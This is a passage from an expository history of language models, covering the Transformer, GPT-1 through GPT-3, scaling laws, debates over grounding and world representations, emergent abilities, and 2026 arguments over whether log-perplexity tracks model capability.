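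Attention on its own ignores word order. To distinguish "The pen was in the inkstand" from "The inkstand was in the pen", the designers add to each word's vector a pattern of numbers that marks the word's position. In a language model built this way, each word can draw only on the words before it, because the model has to predict the next word. To make that prediction, the model converts the last word's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

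These steps need only a list of vectors with positions, with no built-in grammar or dictionary. Engineers can produce such a list from the squares of a photograph, the notes of a tune or the movements of a robot. Vaswani and colleagues already planned to try images, audio and video. They also trained a small Transformer as a parser on about 40,000 sentences, with almost no adjustment for the new task. It scored 91.3, within half a point of the best parser trained on the same data.

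The Transformer began as a translation method, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that its later role was unforeseen. Kearns attributes that role to the fact that developers could train very large Transformers in parallel and the internet supplied enough text to train them on. In the data Kearns uses, the computation used to train language models grew tenfold every five years before 2017 and tenfold every 1.2 years afterwards.

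### What a network learned from shopping reviews

Two months before the Transformer appeared, researchers at OpenAI had found that a network could learn to recognize sentiment just by predicting text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews only to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one character.

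The network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers. After the network had trained for a month, the researchers found that one of these numbers rose when a reviewer was pleased and fell when the reviewer was not. Using that number alone, they could classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 92.3 per cent accuracy. Using all 4,096 raised accuracy to 92.9 per cent, while the best system of the time reached about 94 per cent. When the researchers held that one number at a high value while the network wrote, it produced favourable reviews.

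Knowing a customer's mood helps predict the text of a review, because happy and angry customers choose different words. The network had also learned only what helped it predict its training text. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, its accuracy barely improved however many labelled examples the researchers supplied. They suspected that a network trained only on product reviews had not learned to represent things like hospitality and atmosphere. This gave them a reason to train on more varied text.

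### GPT-1 and BERT: one model, then a little training for each task

In June 2018 OpenAI combined this kind of training with the Transformer in the model now known as GPT-1. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, first trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books. They then *fine-tuned* it, meaning they continued training it on labelled examples of one task, such as choosing the right ending for a story. Earlier researchers had often designed a whole network for each task, but GPT-1 needed only one small added layer.

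GPT-1 achieved the best result to date on 9 of 12 sets of test questions. Training on books improved its scores more than the Transformer design did. In the team's comparison, the full system averaged 74.7 across eight tests, a recurrent network with the same training averaged 69.1, and a Transformer trained only on the labelled examples, without the books, averaged 59.9.

The researchers also tested the model without fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Such methods worked better the longer the model had trained on books.

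Within four months of GPT-1's release, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT scored 80.5 to GPT-1's 72.8. In October 2019 Google announced that it was using BERT in its search engine for about one in ten English queries in the United States. In one of its examples, a query about whether a Brazilian traveller to the US needs a visa, the old engine gave too little weight to the word "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil.

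BERT worked better than GPT-1, but engineers still had to train a separate copy of it for each new task, using thousands of labelled examples.

### GPT-2: tasks that nobody trained it for

OpenAI's next model did without the labelled examples. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described the systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". The researchers reasoned that ordinary web pages contain many unintended demonstrations of tasks. For example, a page that quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English demonstrates translation, and a model has to learn to translate to predict the explanation.

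To train GPT-2, the researchers collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated at least slightly favourably, about 8 million documents or 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a network, about thirteen times as many as GPT-1. To set it a task, the researchers wrote a text that the answer would naturally continue. For a summary, they ended the text with "TL;DR:", which internet users write before a short version of a long post.

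| Task | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | 89 for people |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |
| Answering factual questions | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |

Most of these scores are poor, and Radford and colleagues wrote that the model was far from usable in practice. Two details made them more interesting. The team had removed pages in other languages from the data, so GPT-2 had learned what French it knew from about 10 megabytes that slipped through. And the scores rose with size. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest model in the same series. (Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, managed 17 out of 100.)

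GPT-2 was much better at prediction itself. It set records on seven of eight standard tests without training on any of their texts. One test used the Hutter Prize's original 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, on which GPT-2 averaged 0.93 bits per byte. At that rate the file would shrink to about 11.6 million bytes, compared with 17.1 million for the winning entry of 2006. But GPT-2 could not have won the prize, because its parameters alone fill several gigabytes.

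### Why the next word can depend on subtraction

It may seem odd that practice at guessing words should improve anything except guessing words. Consider a sentence with three gaps:

"Anna dropped five of the twelve wine glasses on the stone floor, swept up the ___, put the other ___ back in the cupboard and, afraid of losing her job, told the manager that the ___ had done it."

The first word is probably "pieces", because glass breaks on stone. The second is "seven", because 12 − 5 = 7. The third might be "cat", because a frightened employee may blame an animal that cannot contradict her.

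A model that can only narrow the second gap to a number from one to eleven might give each number a probability of 1/11. The formula for log-perplexity then gives "seven" a loss of 3.5 bits. A model that can subtract might give "seven" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so it favours any internal process that works out the remainder.

Sentences that require subtraction are rare, though, while nearly every sentence requires grammar. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that a model therefore learns common letters and words first, then grammar, then widely repeated facts. After that, it can reduce its average prediction error further only by getting the rare and difficult words right, which depends on reasoning. The last small improvements in prediction would then matter most. This explains why larger models might acquire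 new abilities, but it does not prove that they will, since a model can also reduce its error by memorising more. Whether a model that correctly fills all three gaps understands what happened to the glasses is a separate dispute.

### The power law

If prediction teaches other abilities, it matters how fast prediction improves. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors, and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. When data and training time were ample, the results fitted a simple formula:

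L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and L is the log-perplexity, in natural logarithms.

For a model with 150 million parameters, the formula gives L = 2.74, which is a perplexity of e^2.74, or about 16. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. With ten times the parameters, L falls to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10. Each doubling of N multiplies L by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so halving L would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

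Similar formulas held for the amount of data and computation. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of one with 48 narrower layers. Recurrent networks fell behind Transformers when a prediction depended on a long stretch of earlier text. But researchers could improve a Transformer by making it larger, without a new theory.

Kaplan and colleagues could not explain the formulas, and they knew that the trend had to end eventually because no model can predict text perfectly. They calculated that the formulas would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. The formulas also do not directly predict abilities. Log-perplexity could improve smoothly while a particular skill appeared suddenly or not at all.

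Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a laboratory with ten times more computation should make its model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that model and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each, with roughly 20 tokens of text for every parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on less than a quarter as much text, using about the same amount of computation. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the disagreement to parameters that Kaplan's team did not count, which make up a large share of a small model. The revision changed how laboratories should balance model size and data, but not the finding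 that prediction improves predictably with scale.

### GPT-3: learning from the prompt

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by May 2020, using the earlier method. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the amount needed for a model of its size according to Hoffmann's rule.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its *prompt*, the text that a user gives a model to continue. They called this *in-context learning*. To have the model correct grammar, for instance, they gave it several faulty sentences, each followed by its correction, and then a faulty sentence on its own. GPT-3 continued with a correction. The examples changed the vectors that attention computed from the prompt, but not the model's parameters. The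 prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Unscrambling the middle of a word | 9% | 26% | 40% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 20% | 27% | 29% |
| Verbal analogies from a US college entrance test | 54% | 59% | 65% |
| General knowledge questions | 64% | 68% | 71% |
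| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The artificial tasks near the top are the most informative, because few web pages contain words such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 could seldom do these tasks from an instruction alone but often could after seeing examples, which suggests that it learned them from the prompt. For translation, the examples more likely helped the model select which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues could not say where most tasks lay between these extremes.

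Arithmetic improved abruptly as the models grew. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80 per cent of the time, while a smaller version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time. Memorisation does not explain this well, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions tested appeared in the training data in the forms that the team searched for, and GPT-3's wrong answers often looked like a failure to carry a 1. However, it had not learned a fully reliable procedure, since it added five-digit numbers correctly only about one time in ten.

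Goertzel complained about programs that could solve analogy questions and do nothing else. GPT-3 beat the average college applicant's score of 57 per cent on the analogies, and it could also write a short news article. Readers asked to tell its articles from human ones were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

Other results were poor. One test gives two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both, the kind of ambiguity Bar-Hillel illustrated with "pen". GPT-3 scored 49 per cent, no better than chance. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. A programming error had left some test questions in its training data. When Brown and colleagues removed the suspect questions from the tests, most scores hardly changed, and they marked or withheld the doubtful results.

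### Who made the bet, and with whose ideas

Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded OpenAI in December 2015 with general intelligence as its goal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and notes that OpenAI's charter describes it similarly. Because this definition is based on performance, OpenAI could regard a model as progress even if it had done nearly all its learning before anyone used it.

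The goal did not determine which method OpenAI chose. In the same years, its researchers trained programs to play the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. Language models were one of several experiments, so they hardly meet Voss's standard for direct work on AGI, which requires the work to be an identified step in a detailed overall plan. Any language-processing team could also have made the case for GPT-1, because it rested on the cost of labelled data.

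Most of the ideas came from outside OpenAI. Google researchers had designed the Transformer. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, also at Google, had trained a network to predict text and then fine-tuned it. The GPT-2 paper cites as an inspiration a Google model that was built to write Wikipedia articles but had also learned to translate names between languages. It thanks several Google staff, including Noam Shazeer, for help with training. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese search company, had published power laws for language models and other networks in 2017.

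The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), says that people trained language models for a purpose and that their generality came as a surprise. That is a fair description of the Transformer's inventors, but it fits OpenAI less well, because by 2019 Radford and colleagues wrote that they wanted to move towards more general systems, and they tested for generality while the results were still bad.

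In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern thought that almost nobody except OpenAI would have spent so much on making a language model larger. He described Google's AI researchers as too practical for such an expensive speculation, and DeepMind as expecting to build intelligence from many separate parts modelled on the brain. OpenAI had less money than either, but it believed that scale would work and acted on that.

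Published opinion from the time gives him some support. In April 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues observed that doubling the size of the largest models had improved accuracy by only 1.5 points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". The following month OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had beaten the record on that test by 8 points when given no examples and by 18 when given some. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that people who later met to discuss GPT-3 found it remarkable that scale alone had produced such abilities.

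### What Google was building at the same time

BERT's success started what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" of ever larger language models. In October 2019 a Google team presented T5, a Transformer with up to 11 billion parameters that treated every task as turning one text into another. A user could write "translate English to German:" or "summarize:" in front of the input, and the same model would translate or summarize it. Unlike GPT-2, T5 had learned these tasks from labelled examples, but both used the same kind of network for every task.

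In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on conversations from social media. Its developers found that versions that predicted text better, as measured by perplexity, almost always gave replies that people judged more sensible and specific. This gave companies that wanted better chatbots a commercial reason to keep improving prediction. Google did not release Meena to the public, citing concerns about safety and bias. Its successor, LaMDA, announced in May 2021, had up to 137 billion parameters, nearly as many as GPT-3.

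The largest Transformers published by organisations other than OpenAI grew more than fiftyfold in sixteen months, from about 300 million parameters with BERT in October 2018 to 17 billion with Microsoft's Turing-NLG in February 2020. At that rate, one of these organisations would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of 2020, about half a year after OpenAI did. If OpenAI had never existed, this would have taken longer, because GPT-2 had encouraged Microsoft and others to build larger models of its type, and LaMDA may owe its size partly to GPT-3.

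Size was necessary, but somebody also had to notice that a large model can learn from its prompt. This might not have taken long, since anyone with such a model could have typed in a few examples. When given examples, OpenAI's version with only 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG's published score on the last-word test.

But a product team has little reason to try. In 2019 it would have found that GPT-2's summaries were no better than random sentences and that fine-tuning on labelled examples gave much better ones, so it would have chosen to fine-tune. Even GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, when the best fine-tuned system scored 89. OpenAI's goal gave it a reason to care about the weaker result, which came from a system that could attempt everything.

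General-purpose models would therefore probably have come from language processing without an AGI laboratory, perhaps one to four years later, because Google had the ideas, the computers and a commercial motive. The delay is a guess, and it could be longer if Gwern is right that few people believed in scale. It fits quite well with Voss's argument that specialised work would eventually converge with work on AGI, but more slowly than a deliberate effort. DeepMind's record is a reason not to give too much credit to the goal of AGI alone. DeepMind had wanted AGI for longer than OpenAI and had far more money, yet it did not publish a language model of this size until December 2021.

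### The premises of 2007 after GPT-3

GPT-3 showed that engineers did not have to build a separate system for every task. Adams and colleagues had complained that IBM would need to reprogram much of Watson for a call centre. A user could switch GPT-3 from grammar to arithmetic by typing different examples, without anyone changing the program, though the results were often worse than a specialised system's.

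Hand-built features did no better. Watson's engineers had written more than a hundred scorers, and Pennachin and Goertzel had reinvented one method after another to fit a common representation of knowledge. In the GPT models, training produced both the features and the common representation. People still chose the data, the network's general design and the prediction task, but their design was much simpler and no longer described the parts of a mind.

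Goertzel's answer about the Hutter Prize also looks wrong. He had expected small improvements in compression to lead nowhere interesting, and doubted that they could feasibly lead to a human-like mind. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, better prediction brought a wider range of abilities at each step, though this does not show that further improvements would produce a human-like mind.

Voss's argument about efficiency still held. A general system uses some of its capacity for other tasks, and in 2020 a fine-tuned T5 beat GPT-3 on most of SuperGLUE with a sixteenth of the parameters. The concern about grounding also still applied. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their model had not learned from video or the physical world, and that a useful assistant might need to pursue goals as well as predict. They expected pure prediction to reach its limits and suggested adding images, reinforcement learning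 and human judgements, which developers soon did.

GPT-3 also learned very inefficiently. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words. *Multimodal Deep Learning* cites an estimate that a young American child hears about 6 million words a year. At that rate, it would take 35,000 years to hear as many words as GPT-3 was trained on. GPT-3 also could not retain what a user taught it. It could use an invented word correctly when the prompt contained examples, but the examples did not change the model, so the user had to supply them again in any new prompt.

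## 2020 to 2026: how much general ability comes from predicting text

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had learned nearly everything it could do by predicting text. That July, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that no system can learn what language means in this way. They separated *form*, the marks, sounds or bytes that make up language, from *meaning*, which they defined as the relation between those forms and what people intend to convey with them. In their view, a system that receives only forms cannot learn this relation, because its data do not include what people intend to convey.

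### The octopus on the cable

They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers are stuck on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how each person will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them in the other's place.

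The octopus can manage small talk. When the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can reply that it is a great idea, because it has seen such replies to other inventions. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to turn a few sticks into a weapon. The octopus knows which words usually occur near "bear" and "stick", but not what either word refers to, so it cannot design a weapon.

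The octopus fails only if the cable carries nothing but form, the emergency is unlike anything the octopus has overheard, and the patterns among words contain too little information about bears and sticks for it to work out a plan.

Developers now train models on captioned photographs and let them run programs and see the results. Bender and Koller's argument does not cover these models, because it is limited to systems trained on form alone. They also allowed for a partial exception within text. They argued that someone who read all the Java code on the internet but never ran any of it would not know what the programs do, although *unit tests* might help. A unit test is a few lines of code that specify what another piece of code should produce, and public code contains a great many of them.

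The bear attack is also less novel for a model trained on much of the web. Bender and Koller typed the islander's plea into GPT-2 and got useless replies. Gwern later tried it on GPT-3, which gave some workable advice. That advice doesn't show that GPT-3 could invent a weapon, because people have written plenty about surviving bears. The example is therefore a poor test of a model trained on so much text.

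Experiments can test whether patterns among words contain enough information. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick drew small grids in typed characters, marked one position in each, and told a language model the word for that position, such as "left". They then tested it on related words they had not demonstrated, such as "right". Smaller models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 was often correct. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another. It needed only a few examples to apply the whole set to the grid, although a typed grid represents only a very small part of the world.

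The objection is still current. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists grounding among the requirements for general intelligence that further scaling cannot meet by itself, and questions whether a model's tokens connect to anything except other tokens. In a model trained only on text they do not, at least at first. But if Patel and Pavlick's result holds more widely, a model that has learned how words relate to each other may need few examples to connect them to something else. The disagreement is also partly about the word "meaning". The islander wants a plan that works, and under the performance definition of AGI it doesn't matter whether her adviser understands the plan as she does.

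### A board that the network never saw

Training a network to predict a sequence can lead it to represent the process that produced the sequence. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. They trained a small Transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as D3 and C5, with no description of the board, the disc colours or the rules.

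After training, only 0.01 per cent of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. To find out whether it was repeating memorised games, the researchers trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with the fourth. This copy predicted an illegal move 0.02 per cent of the time, so memorisation alone cannot explain its success.

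Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a *probe*, to predict from the first network's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when they used an untrained Othello network. The information about the board therefore came from training.

Information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions, so the researchers changed the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then checked which moves the network predicted. The predictions mostly fitted the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 when the researchers left the numbers alone. This worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game can reach. Neel Nanda, another researcher, later found that the network's record of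 the board was simpler than Li's team had thought. It records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers is enough to read this.

This is strong evidence against the view that a predictor can only learn which symbols tend to follow which. However, Othello is an ideal case, because its rules are exact and the list of moves determines the whole board. The network also did worse when Li and colleagues trained it instead on about 140,000 games by skilled players, predicting illegal moves about 5 per cent of the time. There were far fewer of these games, and skilled players avoid most of the positions that random players reach.

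### Using a language network for pictures

If predicting text teaches a network general methods of processing information, those methods should help with data other than text. Kevin Lu and colleagues tested this in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021). They froze about 99.9 per cent of GPT-2's parameters and trained only the input and output layers and a few adjustment settings. The network then had to classify images and protein sequences and solve logic problems on strings of bits. It did about as well as Transformers trained fully on each task.

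The network pretrained on language classified handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy. A frozen network with random parameters instead of pretrained ones reached 92 per cent. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the Transformer's design and the small trained layers, and pretraining on language added about six percentage points.

Danielle Rothermel and colleagues soon found that Lu's team had not properly tuned the *learning rate*, which sets how much each training step changes a network. With better settings, a network trained from scratch beat the frozen language network. Pretraining on language still helped, or at least did no harm, but only when the researchers then trained all of the parameters. Language pretraining had given the network a useful starting point for other data, but had not made it a general processor.

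### Orbits without gravity

An accurate predictor may also fail to learn the rule that produced its data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around stars. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The question was whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, which says that the force between two bodies is

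*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant.

To test whether the network used Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. A network that already used the law should have needed little extra training to get the forces right. But the program found a strange mixture of sines and fractions, which changed when the researchers used different sets of planetary systems. Large general models also failed to recover the law from examples, although it must have appeared many times in their training text.

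A network can predict an orbit without knowing about gravity. Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, decades before Newton explained why. A network that has seen enough of an orbit to work out the ellipse can continue the curve. Training rewards correct positions regardless of how the network finds them, and learning the force would not lower its prediction error.

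In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues followed up this result in *From Kepler to Newton*. They represented positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens and trained the network to tolerate small errors in its input. The network then learned to fit ellipses properly. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, which were too few to fit an ellipse, they found quantities inside it that corresponded to Newton's forces. So a Transformer can learn the deeper rule by prediction if the shallower one stops working. But the researchers chose the restriction using physics they already knew, and they could not do that for an unsolved problem.

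Vafa and other colleagues had found something similar in 2024 with taxi routes in New York. A Transformer trained on efficient routes gave almost perfect directions, but the map they implied contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers forced a detour at 1 per cent of the turns, only about two-thirds of its routes still reached their destinations. A network trained on random routes handled detours much better because, as with random data in Othello, its training data included what happens after unlikely moves.

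Ordinary text is a mixture of these cases. A published proof or a working program tightly limits what can come next, while a horoscope hardly does. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal et al., 2026) argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where people have already written down rigorous abstractions. It proposes building such abstractions for other fields and using them to train small specialist models. The orbit experiment makes this explanation plausible, but another possible reason is that computers can check proofs and programs automatically, which makes mathematics and coding by far the easiest fields for reinforcement learning.

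### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

Kaplan's scaling laws do not predict when a particular ability will appear. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have forecast it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including the ability to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance on this test. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as Chinchilla, did better than chance.

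Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of these jumps. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only when all five are right, the score is *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
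|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left-hand column but seems to go from almost useless to reliable in the right-hand column. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in a large public collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other the correct choice from a list.

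A sudden rise in a score need not mean a sudden change inside the model. But a person who needs a telephone number needs every digit to be right, so the right-hand column is the one that matters to them. It is also easier to choose a measure that shows smooth improvement after an ability has appeared than before.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that language models with the same log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had about the same test scores, even if one was many times larger. They trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. On several tests of knowledge and arithmetic, scores stayed near chance and began to rise only when log-perplexity fell to about 2.2, even when the scoring gave partial credit. This is some of the best evidence that ability goes with prediction and not just with size. It applies to models with the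 same training data and no reinforcement learning.

### The case for prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the boldest version of this argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He writes that the techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, though they may look like a collection of methods for particular abilities. Like Mahoney and Hutter, he treats prediction and compression as equivalent. He therefore considers log-perplexity central to understanding progress, and proposes that AI companies use it when they agree on safety limits.

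Mahoney had argued that a perfect predictor of human text would pass the Turing test. An imperfect predictor can pass for a while, and Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains how to calculate for how long. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a passage of human writing came from a person or from the model, and knows the probabilities that each would give to every token. If the model's log-perplexity is ε above the lowest possible value, each token shifts the evidence towards "person" by ε on average, in natural logarithms. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be ten to one sure therefore needs about

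ln(10) / ε = 2.3 / ε tokens

With ε = 0.1, a model can pass for human over 23 tokens, or about a sentence. With ε = 0.001, it can do so over 2,300 tokens, or several pages, so small gains near the limit greatly increase this length.

Liu used the same calculation to estimate that, if the known scaling law continued, a model that could write scientific papers indistinguishable from human ones would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. But a useful paper does not have to be statistically indistinguishable from a human one, and a scaling law measured with one set of methods does not hold after the methods improve. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer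 than outsiders had assumed.

Pachocki's word "harnessing" also fits how reinforcement learning works, because the procedure can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. A random network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a given 20-token solution once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so training would never begin. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 would write it about once in 87 attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115), which is often enough for training to begin.

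Reinforcement learning does not always need this help. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner, which gives the system something to learn from. A random string of letters is almost never a proof or a working program, so random text provides almost nothing to learn from. Developers have so far always started with a model trained to predict text when building systems with abilities as broad as those of current language models.

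机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models with lower log-perplexity could complete more tasks without first writing out their reasoning. This makes it less likely that the improvement came only from longer or better-trained written reasoning.

### What happened at each level

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, that OpenAI measured 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

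Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls log-perplexity an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. He supports this with OpenAI's own figures. The table combines them with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, as 机器之心 reports them.

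| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | unknown to Anthropic |

If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o was about as uncertain as if choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra among 2.1. These figures are much lower than for ordinary prose because code is more predictable.

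The first three rows are the core of Kaplan's case. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to work through problems at length before answering. They scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although they were no better or hardly better at prediction. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same log-perplexity of 0.279 on Anthropic's test data, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (The two companies' log-perplexities come from different data, so nobody can compare them directly.)

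GPT-4.5 shows what prediction can do with less of this training. A larger model without o1's long reasoning, it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o but 12 lower than o3. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concludes that log-perplexity tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". In other words, a good predictor will usually be at least fairly capable, but later training may make it far more capable.

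Even the lower bound depends on developers trying to predict well. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be very capable but still have infinite log-perplexity, because it gives some text a probability of zero. Kaplan mentions more realistic cases, such as changing the learning rate near the end of pretraining, which can make a model's predictions look worse without weakening the finished product.

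These figures do not refute Pachocki, because he could say that o1 and o3 harnessed more of the intelligence GPT-4o already had. But his claim then becomes hard to test, since any improvement from reinforcement learning would count as better use of what prediction had supplied. A test would need an independent way to measure a model's intelligence before reinforcement learning.

### Two curves over the same years

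The dates support either side less than they seem to. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, differed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability scores rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

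In 2026, by contrast, prediction improved seven times as fast as before, but the capability index did not accelerate nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Log-perplexity measures one prediction at a time, while many benchmarks let a model write pages of working before it answers. A new model might be much better at each step but gain less from long working than its predecessor did, so its benchmark score would rise less than its log-perplexity suggests. METR presents this as a possibility and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

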